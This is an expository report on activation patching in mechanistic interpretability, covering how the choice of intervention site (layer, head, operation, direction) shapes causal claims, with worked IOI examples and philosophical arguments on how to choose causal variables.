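# How the choice of intervention site affects what activation patching can show

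## Activation patching and the parts of a transformer it can target

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a trained neural network contribute to a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input and stores some of the intermediate values it computes, called activations, then runs it on a second input and overwrites the matching values with the stored ones. If the output moves towards the answer the network gave on the first input, the overwritten part carried information that contributed to the difference between the two answers. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine learning research that tries to explain networks by analysing their internal computations. It is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation. *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of such methods by Mueller, Brinkmann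 and colleagues (2024), dates their wider popularity to 2020, when Jesse Vig and colleagues proposed a way to score the causal importance of individual neurons and attention heads.

The intervention site in activation patching is the place whose value the researcher replaces. The researcher chooses the site, which may be the whole output of a layer, with hundreds of numbers in it, one step inside an attention head, or a single number. Grain is how large a part of the computation one site covers. Researchers usually report a patching result as a causal claim about a named part of the network, for instance that a certain head copies a name. The claim might have been different if they had picked a larger or smaller part.

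### Two prompts and three runs

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) describes indirect object identification (IOI) as the most common benchmark for methods that locate a behaviour inside a language model. In this grammatical task, a model given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a number, called a logit, for every token that might come next. The higher the logit, the more probable the token.

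Applied to this task, the procedure that Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend goes as follows.

1. Choose two prompts that are alike except in one respect. The clean prompt is the sentence above. The corrupted prompt could be the same sentence with "Mary gave a drink to" at the end, so that the right answer becomes "John".
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations. This is the clean run.
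3. Run it on the corrupted prompt and note the answer. This is the corrupted run.
4. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, and at the chosen site replace the value with the one from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point from the replaced value.
5. Measure how far the output has moved from the corrupted run's answer towards the clean run's answer.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every other site of interest.

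The usual score for step 5 is the logit difference, which in this case is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, measured it for GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, on 100,000 IOI sentences. The right name led the wrong one by 3.56 on average and came out ahead 99.3% of the time. To compare sites, researchers often rescale the score so that 0 means no recovery of the clean behaviour and 1 means full recovery. In the version of Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, the recovery is

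$$\Delta = \frac{g_{\text{patch}} - g_{\text{corr}}}{g_{\text{clean}} - g_{\text{corr}}}$$

where $g$ is the logit difference in the patched, corrupted or clean run. If the clean run scored 3.5, the corrupted run −3.5 and the patched run 0, the patch would have recovered half of the behaviour. Asiaee also cuts off values below 0 and above 1, because the statistical guarantees in that work need a bounded score. The cut has a price, since a site that pushes the answer in the wrong direction then looks the same as a site with no effect at all.

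Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to other scores because the parts of the network add to it roughly linearly. Probabilities are less suitable because the same increase of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that the logit difference can make damage to the model look like recovery. The corrupted run favours the wrong name, so a patch that damages the model tends to lower that name's logit.

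A patching result also depends on the pair of prompts. Patching identifies sites that process the difference between the prompts, but not sites that process only what they share. If the corrupted prompt changes only which name is repeated, patching a site that encodes that some name comes next will have no effect, even if the model needs that site. Replacing all the names with new ones widens the difference, so patching can detect more sites. Ablation, an older related method, lacks this control because it overwrites the site with zeros or with an average over many inputs, which removes more than one chosen difference.

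### Denoising and noising

The procedure just described, called denoising, copies clean values into the corrupted run. Noising copies corrupted values into the clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, denoising tests whether the site is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether the site is necessary to maintain it.

It is tempting to treat the two as mirror images, and they are not. Write $a$ for the clean input, $a'$ for the corrupted input and $M$ for the site, and let $Y(a', M(a))$ be the score when the model runs on $a'$ while $M$ has the value it takes on $a$. In the notation of Vaidvanathan and colleagues, the two effects are

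$$\text{denoising: } Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a') \qquad \text{noising: } Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$$

Both expressions compare the same two values of $M$, but the rest of the network is corrupted in one and clean in the other.

Heimersheim and Nanda give an example of why the choice between noising and denoising can matter. Suppose that components A and B both feed into C, and that C produces the right answer only if both are in their clean state. Denoising A alone does not restore the answer, because B is still corrupted, but noising A alone breaks the behaviour. If C instead needs only one of the two, denoising A is enough to restore the answer, while noising A has no effect because B is still clean. A researcher who ran only one kind of patch would therefore miss both A and B in one of these circuits.

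Real models contain both arrangements. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads of GPT-2 small on the IOI task by noising and again by denoising, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.919 if the corrupted prompts swapped the two names, but only 0.509 if they used three unrelated names. They trace the gap to interaction effects, the part of an effect that depends on two things changing together. *HydraHead* (2026) still takes a large drop in the logit difference under noising as a sign that a head is indispensable, and a negligible change as a sign that it is dispensable. The second inference is unsafe. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the heads that copy the answer in GPT-2 small with averages, the logit difference fell by just 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

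Successful denoising does not show that the computation took place at the patched site, because an activation late in the network already includes the results of earlier layers. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into the answer. Denoising the head alone does not restore "Prize", but denoising the neuron alone does, because its stored value already reflects a clean head and clean words.

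### One layer, operation by operation

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The heads move information between token positions, while the MLP processes each position separately. The model keeps a vector of 768 numbers at each position, and every head and MLP adds its output to that vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. This way of describing transformers comes largely from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

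The literature has no standard terms for the two kinds of quantity that a layer computes. In this report, a variable is module-level if it stands for the whole output of a named part, such as a layer, an MLP or an attention head, and operation-level if it stands for one step inside a module. The table follows a single layer from start to finish, where $x_t$ is the residual stream at position $t$ at the start of the layer. The $W$ matrices and the vector $g$ are learned weights, and the equations omit bias terms.

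| Operation | Equation | Kind of variable |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, with mean $\mu_t$ and scale $\sigma_t$ | $n_t = g \odot (x_t - \mu_t)/\sigma_t$ | operation-level |
| Queries | $q_t = W_Q n_t$ | operation-level |
| Keys | $k_u = W_K n_u$ | operation-level |
| Values | $v_u = W_V n_u$ | operation-level |
| Attention pattern | $A_{t,u} = \mathrm{softmax}_{u \le t}(q_t \cdot k_u / \sqrt{64})$ | operation-level |
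| Head output | $h_t = W_O \sum_{u \le t} A_{t,u} v_u$ | module-level |
| Attention-layer output (sum over 12 heads) | $a_t = \sum_j h_t^{(j)}$ | module-level |
| First addition to the residual stream | $r_t = x_t + a_t$ | module-level |
| MLP output, with a second normalisation | $m_t = W_2 f(W_1 \mathrm{norm}(r_t))$ | module-level |
| Second addition, which gives the layer's output | $x'_t = r_t + m_t$ | module-level |

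For each position $t$, a head's attention pattern is a set of weights that sum to 1, one for every position up to and including $t$. The head "attends" to the positions where the weights are large. Queries and keys together determine the weights, and values determine what the head takes from each position. A head's selection of positions is therefore separable from what it moves from them.

Denoising patches on a head's output, pattern and values generally make the head contribute three different vectors. Let $A$ and $v$ be the head's pattern and values in the clean run, and $A'$ and $v'$ those in the corrupted run. Patching the output installs $W_O \sum A v$, patching only the pattern gives $W_O \sum A v'$, and patching only the values gives $W_O \sum A' v$. These coincide only in special cases. For instance, if the two prompts give the head the same values, patching the pattern has the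 same effect as patching the output. The output patch also replaces only the head's output, leaving the queries, pattern and values that the corrupted run computed for that head unchanged.

Many studies never descend to this level. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, who worked with a 7-billion-parameter model at Google DeepMind, write a whole layer in one line:

$$z_t^l = z_t^{l-1} + a_t^l + m_t^l$$

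Here $z$ is the residual stream, and all the terms are module-level. Their account still has to include one operation, normalisation. Its scale depends on the entire residual stream, so a change in one component's output can rescale the contributions of all the others. To measure what each layer contributes directly to the logits, they hold the scale of the final normalisation at its value in the ordinary run, because the contribution is linear only when that scale is fixed.

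### Finer sites, and the paths between them

Arranged roughly from coarse to fine, the sites that Mueller and colleagues and Heimersheim and Nanda discuss are these:

- The output of a full layer, often at one token position. There are few layers, so even slow methods can cover them all, but a layer encodes many things at once, and a positive result leaves it unclear which of them mattered.
- The output of one submodule, that is, of an attention layer or an MLP.
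- The output of one attention head. GPT-2 small has 144 of these, few enough to patch one by one.
- A neuron, meaning one coordinate of an activation vector, or a set of neurons. Single neurons are easy to go through exhaustively, whereas a vector of $n$ neurons has $2^n$ subsets. Mueller and colleagues also object that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.
- A direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons, or a subspace that several directions span. The number of candidates is infinite, so a researcher has to find them with some further procedure.
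- A learned feature. This usually comes from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to re-describe activations as combinations of a few active units.

A transformer's architecture defines its heads, neurons and layers. Directions and learned features depend on weights the researcher adds, and the method used to find them can introduce its own errors.

A patch that replaces only the part of an activation lying along chosen directions is a subspace patch. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, regard most other patches as special cases of it. With $h_{\text{src}}$ for the stored activation and $h_{\text{trg}}$ for the one it partly replaces, the new activation is

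$$\hat{h} = W^{-1}\big((I - D)\,W h_{\text{trg}} + D\,W h_{\text{src}}\big)$$

The matrix $W$ converts the activation vector to a new set of coordinates, and $D$ has ones on its diagonal for the coordinates to replace and zeros elsewhere. If $W$ is the identity and $D$ contains a single one, the patch replaces a single neuron. If $D$ is the identity, the patch replaces the whole vector.

The formula does not cover everything in the table above. An attention pattern is one of two factors that produce a head's output, rather than a portion of that output, so in general no choice of $W$ and $D$ applied to the output will isolate the pattern. A patch can therefore become finer in two ways, by taking less of a vector or by dividing a module into successive steps. Researchers' lists mostly follow the size of the vector, which makes the second way easy to forget.

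A patch can also target a connection between components. An ordinary patch affects everything downstream, whereas path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced under that name, lets the replaced value reach only chosen recipients. The model runs on its original prompt, except that a sending head's output takes its value from the other prompt along direct routes to the recipients. These routes pass through the residual stream and the MLPs but not through other heads. From the recipients onwards, the model computes as normal. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that patching the direct path from A to the output C can distinguish two structures that patching whole components cannot. In one, A influences C only through B. In the other, A influences C directly, while B reads from A and boosts or dampens the signal. The recipient may also be a single operation, such as a later head's queries. Wang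 and colleagues patched paths to queries and values to work out how the heads of the IOI circuit depend on one another.

### Reading a network as a causal model

Researchers who call the result of a patch causal usually rely on the framework of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its central object, the structural causal model, has four ingredients:

- exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model;
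- endogenous variables, whose values the model determines;
- a function for each endogenous variable, which computes it from its direct causes;
- a probability distribution over the exogenous variables.

An intervention, written $do(Z = z')$, replaces the function for $Z$ with the constant $z'$ and leaves every other function alone.

A neural network fits this scheme with almost no adjustment. McGrath and colleagues state that the network's compute graph is its causal graph. The input is exogenous, the activations and logits are endogenous, and the trained weights fix the functions. Asiaee's small example is a chain of three functions. The first computes a hidden layer $H_1$ from the input, the second computes a hidden layer $H_2$ from $H_1$, and the third, $f_3$, computes the output from $H_2$. Nothing in the chain is random except the choice of input. Patching the second layer with its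 value from another input $x'$ means performing $do(H_2 = h_2(x'))$ and computing the output from it with $f_3$. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how a Llama model adds numbers, uses the same kind of causal model both for the network and for hypotheses about the algorithm the network implements.

Researchers in most sciences intervene to learn what causes what, but the wiring of a neural network is known in advance. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) points out that interventions on single neurons would reveal links to all the neurons downstream and so merely reproduce the architecture. Beyond this, patching can show how large an effect is and on which prompts it occurs.

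The framework does not specify, however, how finely to divide the model into variables. McGrath and colleagues use the residual stream and the outputs of attention layers and MLPs as variables. Asiaee's example has one variable per layer, and *The Tangled Web They Weave* has one per neuron. A researcher could also draw a graph with separate nodes for queries, keys, values and attention patterns. Each of these graphs correctly describes what the computer executes, and the $do$ operation is well defined in all of them.

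### What makes an intervention ideal

The philosopher James Woodward has spelled out what an intervention on $X$ must be like if it is to reveal the effect of $X$ on $Y$. According to the summary by Dong, in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, an ideal intervention meets three conditions. In plain words:

1. The intervention alone settles the value of $X$, and the usual causes of $X$ no longer influence it.
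2. The intervention affects $Y$, if it does so at all, only by way of $X$.
3. The intervention is statistically independent of any other cause of $Y$ that acts by a route avoiding $X$.

The barometer example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* shows why these conditions matter. Air pressure affects both the position of the needle and the chance of a storm, so the two are correlated. If an experimenter sets the needle by hand to positions chosen by a randomising device, its position no longer depends on air pressure. Storms are then equally likely whatever the needle shows, so the needle does not cause them. If the experimenter instead checks the air pressure and sets the needle to match, the third condition fails, and the needle still predicts storms although it has no influence on them. The same entry illustrates a failure of the second condition with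 a drug trial in which patients recover because of a placebo effect, so giving them the drug helps, but not through the action of the drug itself.

The sources just mentioned discuss causal inference in general, so whether a patch is an ideal intervention has to be argued separately. A patch meets the first condition by construction, because the program discards whatever value the network computed at the site. It meets the third if the patched and unpatched runs use the same prompt, because everything that does not depend on the site is then identical in both. Whether it meets the second depends on which variable $X$ the claim is about. If $X$ is the vector that the researcher overwrote, every effect of the patch passes through $X$. But researchers usually want to claim more, such as that a head moves a name or that a layer stores a fact, and the vector may carry other information too, so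 some effects of the patch may not pass through $X$.

Dong points out that the definition presupposes a chosen set of variables, and that the standard framework has no procedure for checking whether the choice was a good one. Dong also notes that the definition assumes the variables do not stand in noncausal relations to one another. If a model includes both a variable and the lower-level variable that realises it, the second condition needs rewording, because a change in one is also a change in the other. A layer's output and the neurons that make it up are related in this way. A head's attention pattern and its output are instead related as cause and effect, since the head computes the pattern first and then uses it to compute the output. Moving to a finer grain can therefore mean moving to a variable's parts or to its causes, and the same verdict may not suit both.

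The encyclopedia entry also treats effects as relative to background circumstances. In a nonlinear system, the effect of changing $X$ depends on the values of the other causes of $Y$, so anyone reporting the effect has to give those values. Denoising and noising measure the same change in the site against two different backgrounds, so disagreement between them does not alone indicate an error in either.

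### The running case

Wang and colleagues explained the IOI behaviour of GPT-2 small by a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven groups. Heads are labelled by layer and number within the layer, both counted from zero. In the sentence about Mary and John, duplicate token heads detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, and previous token heads together with induction heads get the same information by a longer route. The four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10; the S stands for "subject") pass it to the end of the sentence, where it alters the queries of the name mover heads so that they attend less to "John". The three name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. Two negative name mover heads (10.7 and 11.10) work against the right answer, and eight backup name mover heads move the name mainly when the regular ones are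 disabled. With everything outside the circuit knocked out, the model kept 87% of its logit difference. The account is still in use, though a re-analysis in *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) counts far fewer heads as sufficient. At a threshold of 0.9, its smallest sufficient set in GPT-2 small consists of three of the four S-inhibition heads.

Two researchers might study head 9.9 with the same pair of prompts and reach different conclusions. One copies the head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run, sees the answer shift towards "Mary", and reports that the head helps to determine which name the model chooses. The other copies only the head's values, sees no shift, and reports that what the head transports makes no difference to the choice. Neither researcher's code has a bug, and both patched a variable that appears in a correct causal graph of the network.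 If two researchers patch the same computation at different levels of detail and disagree, has one of them made a mistake?

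## The view that every patch supports a true claim about its own site

On this view, a patch always supports a true causal claim, so long as the claim concerns only the site that the researcher overwrote and the prompts used. Two researchers who patch different sites can both be right, because each measured the effect of changing a different value. The case for the view combines machine learning papers that treat networks as causal models with philosophical work on how to choose causal variables. The philosophers were not writing about patching, so applying their arguments to networks is an extra step.

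### Why coarse and fine results cannot contradict each other

Patching requires far less inference than a drug trial. In a trial, the experimenters decide who gets the pill and then have to infer what it did inside the body. In patching, the researcher has all the weights, can compute every activation on every prompt, and chooses the exact numbers that go into the site.

Write $F(x, i)$ for the output when the network runs on prompt $x$ under intervention $i$, where $i$ is a list of sites and the values to put there. Since $F$ is a function, it returns one output for each prompt and list. Two patching results could contradict each other only if they gave different outputs for the same prompt and the same list. A coarse patch and a fine patch use different lists. Overwriting a module's output $h$ with a stored vector $h^*$ is the same act as overwriting all its coordinates together:

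$$do(h = h^*) \;\equiv\; do(h_1 = h_1^*, \dots, h_{768} = h_{768}^*)$$

Overwriting only the first coordinate is a different intervention, and it need not have the same effect or a proportionate share of it. Suppose the output is the product of two coordinates, both 0 in the corrupted run and both 1 in the clean run. Patching either one alone leaves the output at 0, while patching both raises it to 1. These results are consistent, since the same multiplication produces all three. The results of the two patches on head 9.9 don't contradict each other either, because one patch overwrites the head's output and the other overwrites its values.

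The argument assumes that the same computation always gives the same output, which is nearly true. Computers round, so a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Zhu (2026), in *From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence*, measured this effect in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model that sends each token through six of its many subnetworks and adds up their outputs. Six terms can be added in 720 orders. Under one rounding scheme, these orders fell into 360 distinct classes at a single layer. After a Chinese prompt about a phone call from a friend, 202 of the classes led to a continuation about layoffs, 113 to one about hiring and 45 to something else. Under another scheme, which matched the model's normal behaviour, the order never changed the text in Zhu's tests. So $F$ depends on the machine's arithmetic as well as the weights, and researchers comparing patches should run them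 all with the same software and settings.

### What a patching claim has to name

McGrath and colleagues stated early on that a network's compute graph is its causal graph. They added that this does not mean networks learn causal models of the world.

McGrath and colleagues measured the effect of an attention layer in two ways, and the results differed even though both were correct. The total effect is the change in the output when the layer's value changes and everything downstream responds. The direct effect counts only what travels straight from the layer to the logits. The researchers expected the total effect to be at least as large, because disabling a layer should also damage whatever depends on it. On prompts that called for factual knowledge, the two measures correlated poorly and the direct effect was usually larger, because later layers partly compensated for the missing one. A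 layer could therefore contribute a lot directly to the logits even though removing it changed the output little.

More recent work builds the test population into the claim. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), the causal model consists of a network together with a distribution of inputs, and a causal query is any well-defined quantity about that pair, such as the output distribution when a given activation has a given value. The same network on different prompts is then a different causal model. Asiaee writes the patching claim itself as an average. For a set of components $S$ and prompt pairs $X$ from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, it is

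$$\mu(S) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\Delta(S, X)\big]$$

where $\Delta$ is the recovery score. If the researcher also draws the interventions at random, the average runs over their distribution too, and changing that distribution changes the claim. In one of Asiaee's examples, a random mask selects the coordinates to swap. Selecting each with probability 0.1 tests an explanation under mild disturbances, while a probability of 0.5 tests it under much more severe ones. An average of this kind also needs a sample size. By the simplest bound that Asiaee gives, a researcher who wants to know the mean recovery to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, needs 738 prompt pairs.

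For head 9.9, the claim would be that copying its output from the clean run to the corrupted run recovers a certain average share of the logit difference over a stated set of IOI sentences. The shorter claim "Head 9.9 moves names" omits most of these details.

Researchers can easily name the wrong site. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) compared transformers with Mamba models, which process text through a recurrent state instead of attention. A Mamba block returns two tensors, its own output and the residual stream before that output is added. Code that stores only the second is one block behind, and the stored values differ from the true ones by 31% in the middle of the network and over 90% at either end. Software for another family of models returns the residual stream after each layer except the last, where it returns a normalised version. A researcher who reads one tensor and overwrites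 the other gets no error message. The measurement is still a fact about some site, but the researcher attributes it to another.

The description of what changed can also be wrong. Jiang trained probes, simple classifiers that read a quantity off a layer's activations, and then deleted the direction that each probe had found. On a task about how deeply brackets are nested, this reduced the model's accuracy by close to a third. But a new probe trained on the altered activations read the depth as well as before, so the layer still held that information. This can happen if a layer stores the same quantity twice, as $(y, y)$. Deleting the first copy disables any later step that reads it but leaves the second copy intact. The loss of accuracy supports a claim about the deleted direction, but it doesn't show whether the model could do without the information.

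### Causes relative to a set of variables

A critic may reply that causes are supposed to be part of the world, whereas here they seem to depend on how somebody divides up a network. Woodward's definition of direct cause makes this kind of dependence explicit. $X$ is a direct cause of $Y$ relative to a set of variables if some intervention on $X$ changes $Y$ while other interventions hold everything else in the set fixed. In a chain from $X$ through $Y$ to $Z$, $X$ is therefore a direct cause of $Z$ only if the set leaves out $Y$.

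Sometimes the set of variables even determines whether an effect exists. Suppose that $P$ raises $Q$ by 2 directly, and also raises $R$, which lowers $Q$ by 2. If the set contains only $P$ and $Q$, no intervention on $P$ changes $Q$. If it also contains $R$, a researcher can hold $R$ fixed, and then $P$ changes $Q$ by 2. McGrath and colleagues studied a model whose layers compensate for one another in a similar way, although the cancellation was only partial.

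The philosopher Michael Strevens objected that such a theory makes causation relative to a representation. Woodward answered that $X$ is a cause of $Y$ without qualification if it counts as one in at least one set of variables. This answer is of little use for a network. If a researcher may hold anything else fixed, nearly every activation will have some influence on the output, and calling a head a cause will no longer distinguish it from its neighbours. A defender of the site view does better to accept that causation is relative to the choice of variables. This need not make causal claims subjective, because once someone has chosen the variables, what happens under each manipulation is a matter of fact.

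The relativity reaches as far as the question of which variable an act manipulates. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, describes two particles on a line, at positions $P_1$ and $P_2$. Neither affects the other, and each stays where it is until something moves it. One can give the same information with two other variables:

$$C = 2P_1 + P_2 \qquad D = P_1 + 2P_2$$

$C$ and $D$ together determine $P_1$ and $P_2$, since $P_1 = (2C - D)/3$ and $P_2 = (2D - C)/3$. Spirtes starts the particles at 2 and 3 and moves the first one to 0. The second act in the table follows from the same equations.

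| | $P_1$ | $P_2$ | $C$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Set $P_1$ to 0 and leave $P_2$ alone | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Set $C$ to 4 and leave $D$ alone | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Moving the first particle changes one variable in the first description and two in the second. Setting $C$ alone changes one variable in the second description but moves both particles. Whether the experimenter changed only one thing therefore depends on the description.

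Spirtes considers the reply that the positions are the real variables because the particles occupy separate regions of space. Changing $C$ while holding $D$ fixed would require moving both particles by coordinated amounts, and no reliable mechanism could do that across a distance. Spirtes grants that this reply may work for particles. But predictions about a manipulation do not depend on whether anyone can carry it out reliably, and in psychology, biology and economics the relevant properties often share the same region, as inflation and GDP do.

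The reply is weaker still for a neural network. If two neurons with activations 2 and 3 replace the particles, a program can set $C$ alone as easily as the first neuron alone, because in both cases it just writes numbers into a vector. Subspace patches do this routinely. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes the related point about circuits that changing the basis of a hidden variable, together with the function attached to it, gives a new causal model that is just as faithful to the network.

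*Green and grue causal variables* extends Spirtes's result to linear structural equation models in general, and explores whether the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler systems, might help to choose the right variables. The possibility of intervening can do little to narrow the choice in a network where a researcher can intervene on everything. In the scenarios described in *Phenomenological Causality* (2022), causal relations between quantities become well defined only after someone specifies which elementary actions count as interventions on them. Patching code supplies such a specification, but the paper's framework does not itself explain why some actions should be more elementary than others.

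Patching results are relative to the test cases as well as the site. McDonald argues in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation* that a causal model is accurate only relative to a space of possibilities. In patching, the prompt pairs define much of that space.

Spirtes's example covers only some disagreements between grains. In it, $C$ and $D$ redescribe the positions at the same moment and do not result from them. A layer's output relates in the same way to its neurons, or to the same vector in other coordinates. But a head's attention pattern is a cause of the head's output, and nobody can recover the pattern from the output alone. For patches to the pattern and the output, defenders of the view have to rely on the simpler argument that the two patches are different acts.

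### A patch that cannot fail

If every patch supports a true claim, it is worth asking how little such a claim can convey. Let $R_l(x)$ be the residual stream at every position after layer $l$, when the network runs on prompt $x$. The later layers read nothing else, so the output is some function $G_l$ of $R_l$. Now patch all of it from the clean prompt $a$ into a run on the corrupted prompt $a'$:

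$$Y(a', R_l(a)) = G_l(R_l(a)) = Y(a)$$

The recovery is exactly 1 at every layer, for every behaviour and for any two prompts of equal length that produce different scores. It would also be 1 in a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing findings with those from a randomised network for this sort of reason, and here the comparison would show no difference.

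Zhu has checked a version of the equation bit for bit. In the first run, Zhu changed the order of addition at layer 5 while the model processed one token, and recorded the resulting state, a vector of 16,384 numbers. In the second run, Zhu used the normal order, then added the difference between the recorded state and the normal one to the state after that layer. All 339 layer states recorded from there on, across this token and seven more, were identical to those of the first run.

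The equation applies only to the next token. When a model generates several tokens, each new one also depends on keys and values that earlier layers stored at previous positions. A residual-stream patch at layer $l$ leaves those from layers before $l$ corrupted. To carry a difference from one token to the next, Zhu had to restore the model's entire attention memory, almost 5.9 million numbers. After that, all 301 layer states over the following seven tokens agreed.

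"Restoring the whole residual stream restores the answer" is a true causal claim, but it would be true whatever the network's mechanism, so it cannot be evidence for one hypothesis about the network over another. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes an extreme of the same kind, a trivial causal model that every network has, in which the only hidden variable is the network's entire output.

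A defender of the view can accept that some patches are bound to succeed. The view holds only that every patch supports a true claim about its site, and a patch that must succeed is still useful for finding bugs. But if even this patch supports a true claim, then truth is not what makes one patch more worth running than another. As the site shrinks to one position, one head or one direction, the patch could succeed or fail, so its result starts to provide information. The view doesn't specify how much, or whether a researcher always learns more from a smaller site.

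### An effect at a site and the source of the signal

Even when a small patch succeeds, the site's effect may originate further upstream. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, raise the problem that a module can look critical because it collects or amplifies signals from earlier modules, although its own weights do not encode the ability in question.

To separate the two cases, Sun and colleagues took pairs of models with the same architecture, a base model and a version trained to follow instructions, and gave both the same input. Weight patching copies one component's weights from the trained model into the base model, which then runs as usual. Activation patching here copies the component's activation from the trained model into the base model instead. The score for both methods is how far the base model's internal state moves towards the trained model's, along a direction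 that they associate with the instruction.

A chain of two components illustrates the difference. An early neuron computes $u = wx$, and a later head passes $u$ on unchanged. The trained model has $w = 1$ and the base model has $w = 0$. Copying the head's activation from the trained model into the base model restores the signal completely. Copying the neuron's weight does too, but copying the head's weights has no effect because they are the same in both models.

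The real models showed a similar division. On a task that required answers in capital letters, activation patching in Llama-3.2-3B mostly picked out heads in the middle layers, along with some nearby neurons, while weight patching shifted towards neurons in the early layers. The two lists had limited overlap. Disabling a few of the heads badly damaged performance, but restoring those heads alone recovered little of it. Disabling the early neurons did more damage, and restoring them recovered much more.

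Sun and colleagues also traced which neurons supply the top 20 heads from activation patching, and compared them with the neurons that weight patching had found. In Llama-3.2-3B, averaged over six tasks, the overlap was 0.54 for the best-matching head and 0.35 across all 20. This fits the idea that the early neurons feed the heads, though not perfectly. Some of the overlap may come from the method, since both the tracing and the fast version of weight patching multiply weight differences by gradients. The contrast between heads and neurons also calls for caution, because the researchers copied only the query and output weights for each head. They left out the key and value weights, which heads may share, so a head whose keys or values had changed would score too low.

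Sun and colleagues do not regard the small overlap as an inconsistency, because the two methods "probe different causal objects", and the site view implies the same. In the structural causal model, activation patching replaces a component's function with a constant, whereas weight patching replaces it with another function that still responds to its inputs. A head that relays a signal will therefore have a large effect under activation patching and little or none under weight patching, and both results are correct. But the site view covers only interventions that have been carried out, so it does not guarantee the results of a gradient approximation, which replaces nothing. For single neurons in a 13-billion-parameter model, exact weight patching took about 20 days of computing and a gradient approximation took 28 seconds, but the two shared only 49% of their top 1,000 neurons.

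The reply works because it keeps the claim narrow, but published claims are rarely that narrow. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists a mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim as one of four ways interpretability goes wrong. In the IOI circuit, the clean output of head 9.9 already reflects what the S-inhibition heads did to its queries. Copying that output shows that the vector can move the answer towards "Mary", but not that head 9.9 computed which name to give. Even the more modest claim that "changing the head's output" changes the answer covers more than one stored vector, so it needs a further premise about which other vectors would have had the same effect.

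## The view that module-level claims are ambiguous

When a researcher patches the output of head 9.9, the program copies a vector of 768 exact numbers. The resulting claim is usually about "the head's output" or "the name that the head carries", and many different vectors fit either description. If some of those vectors would have changed the model's answer and others would not, the claim does not describe a single change with a single effect. Philosophers and epidemiologists know this problem from studies of diets and drugs, but applying their work to patching is again an extrapolation.

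### Two ways to reach a medium cholesterol level

The standard example comes from Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. Total cholesterol has two components, LDL and HDL. In the example, LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it. Each is either low or high. The total is low if both are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise. In the imagined population, 20% have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, and the two are independent. The last two columns give the risk of heart disease in two versions of the example.

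| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of population | Risk if HDL and LDL have opposite effects | Risk if only the total matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.48 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.32 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| High | High | High | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Suppose HDL and LDL cholesterol have opposite effects on the risk of heart disease, and a doctor wants to know how setting total cholesterol to a medium level would change that risk. The risk in the whole population is 0.484. A treatment that reaches the medium level with high HDL and low LDL lowers the risk to 0.1, while one that reaches it with low HDL and high LDL raises the risk to 0.8. Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation ambiguous when the value it sets leaves open the values of the underlying causes.

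A randomised trial would not reveal this. Suppose a drug gives every patient a medium total, with high HDL and low LDL in a fraction $p$ of them and the reverse in the rest. The trial will find a risk of

$$0.1\,p + 0.8\,(1 - p)$$

which is 0.625 if $p$ is a quarter. That figure is correct for the drug. But nothing in the data would warn the experimenters that another drug, with the same effect on total cholesterol, could have produced a risk of 0.1. Randomisation makes the two groups of patients alike before treatment, and it has no control over what the drug then does to HDL and LDL.

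According to Spirtes and Scheines, someone who knows only that the total will be medium can give the whole range of possible risks, assign prior probabilities to the mixtures, or answer "can't tell". The trial produces a single figure, which would be misleading to report without saying that other figures are possible.

In the other version of the example, only the total matters for heart disease. Both mixtures then give a risk of 0.3, so setting the total to medium has a determinate effect on heart disease, even though it doesn't fix the individual levels of HDL and LDL. But HDL also causes another illness, Disease 1, whose probability is 0.9 if HDL is high and 0.2 if it is low. Anyone who sets the total to medium can therefore predict the risk of heart disease but not that of Disease 1.

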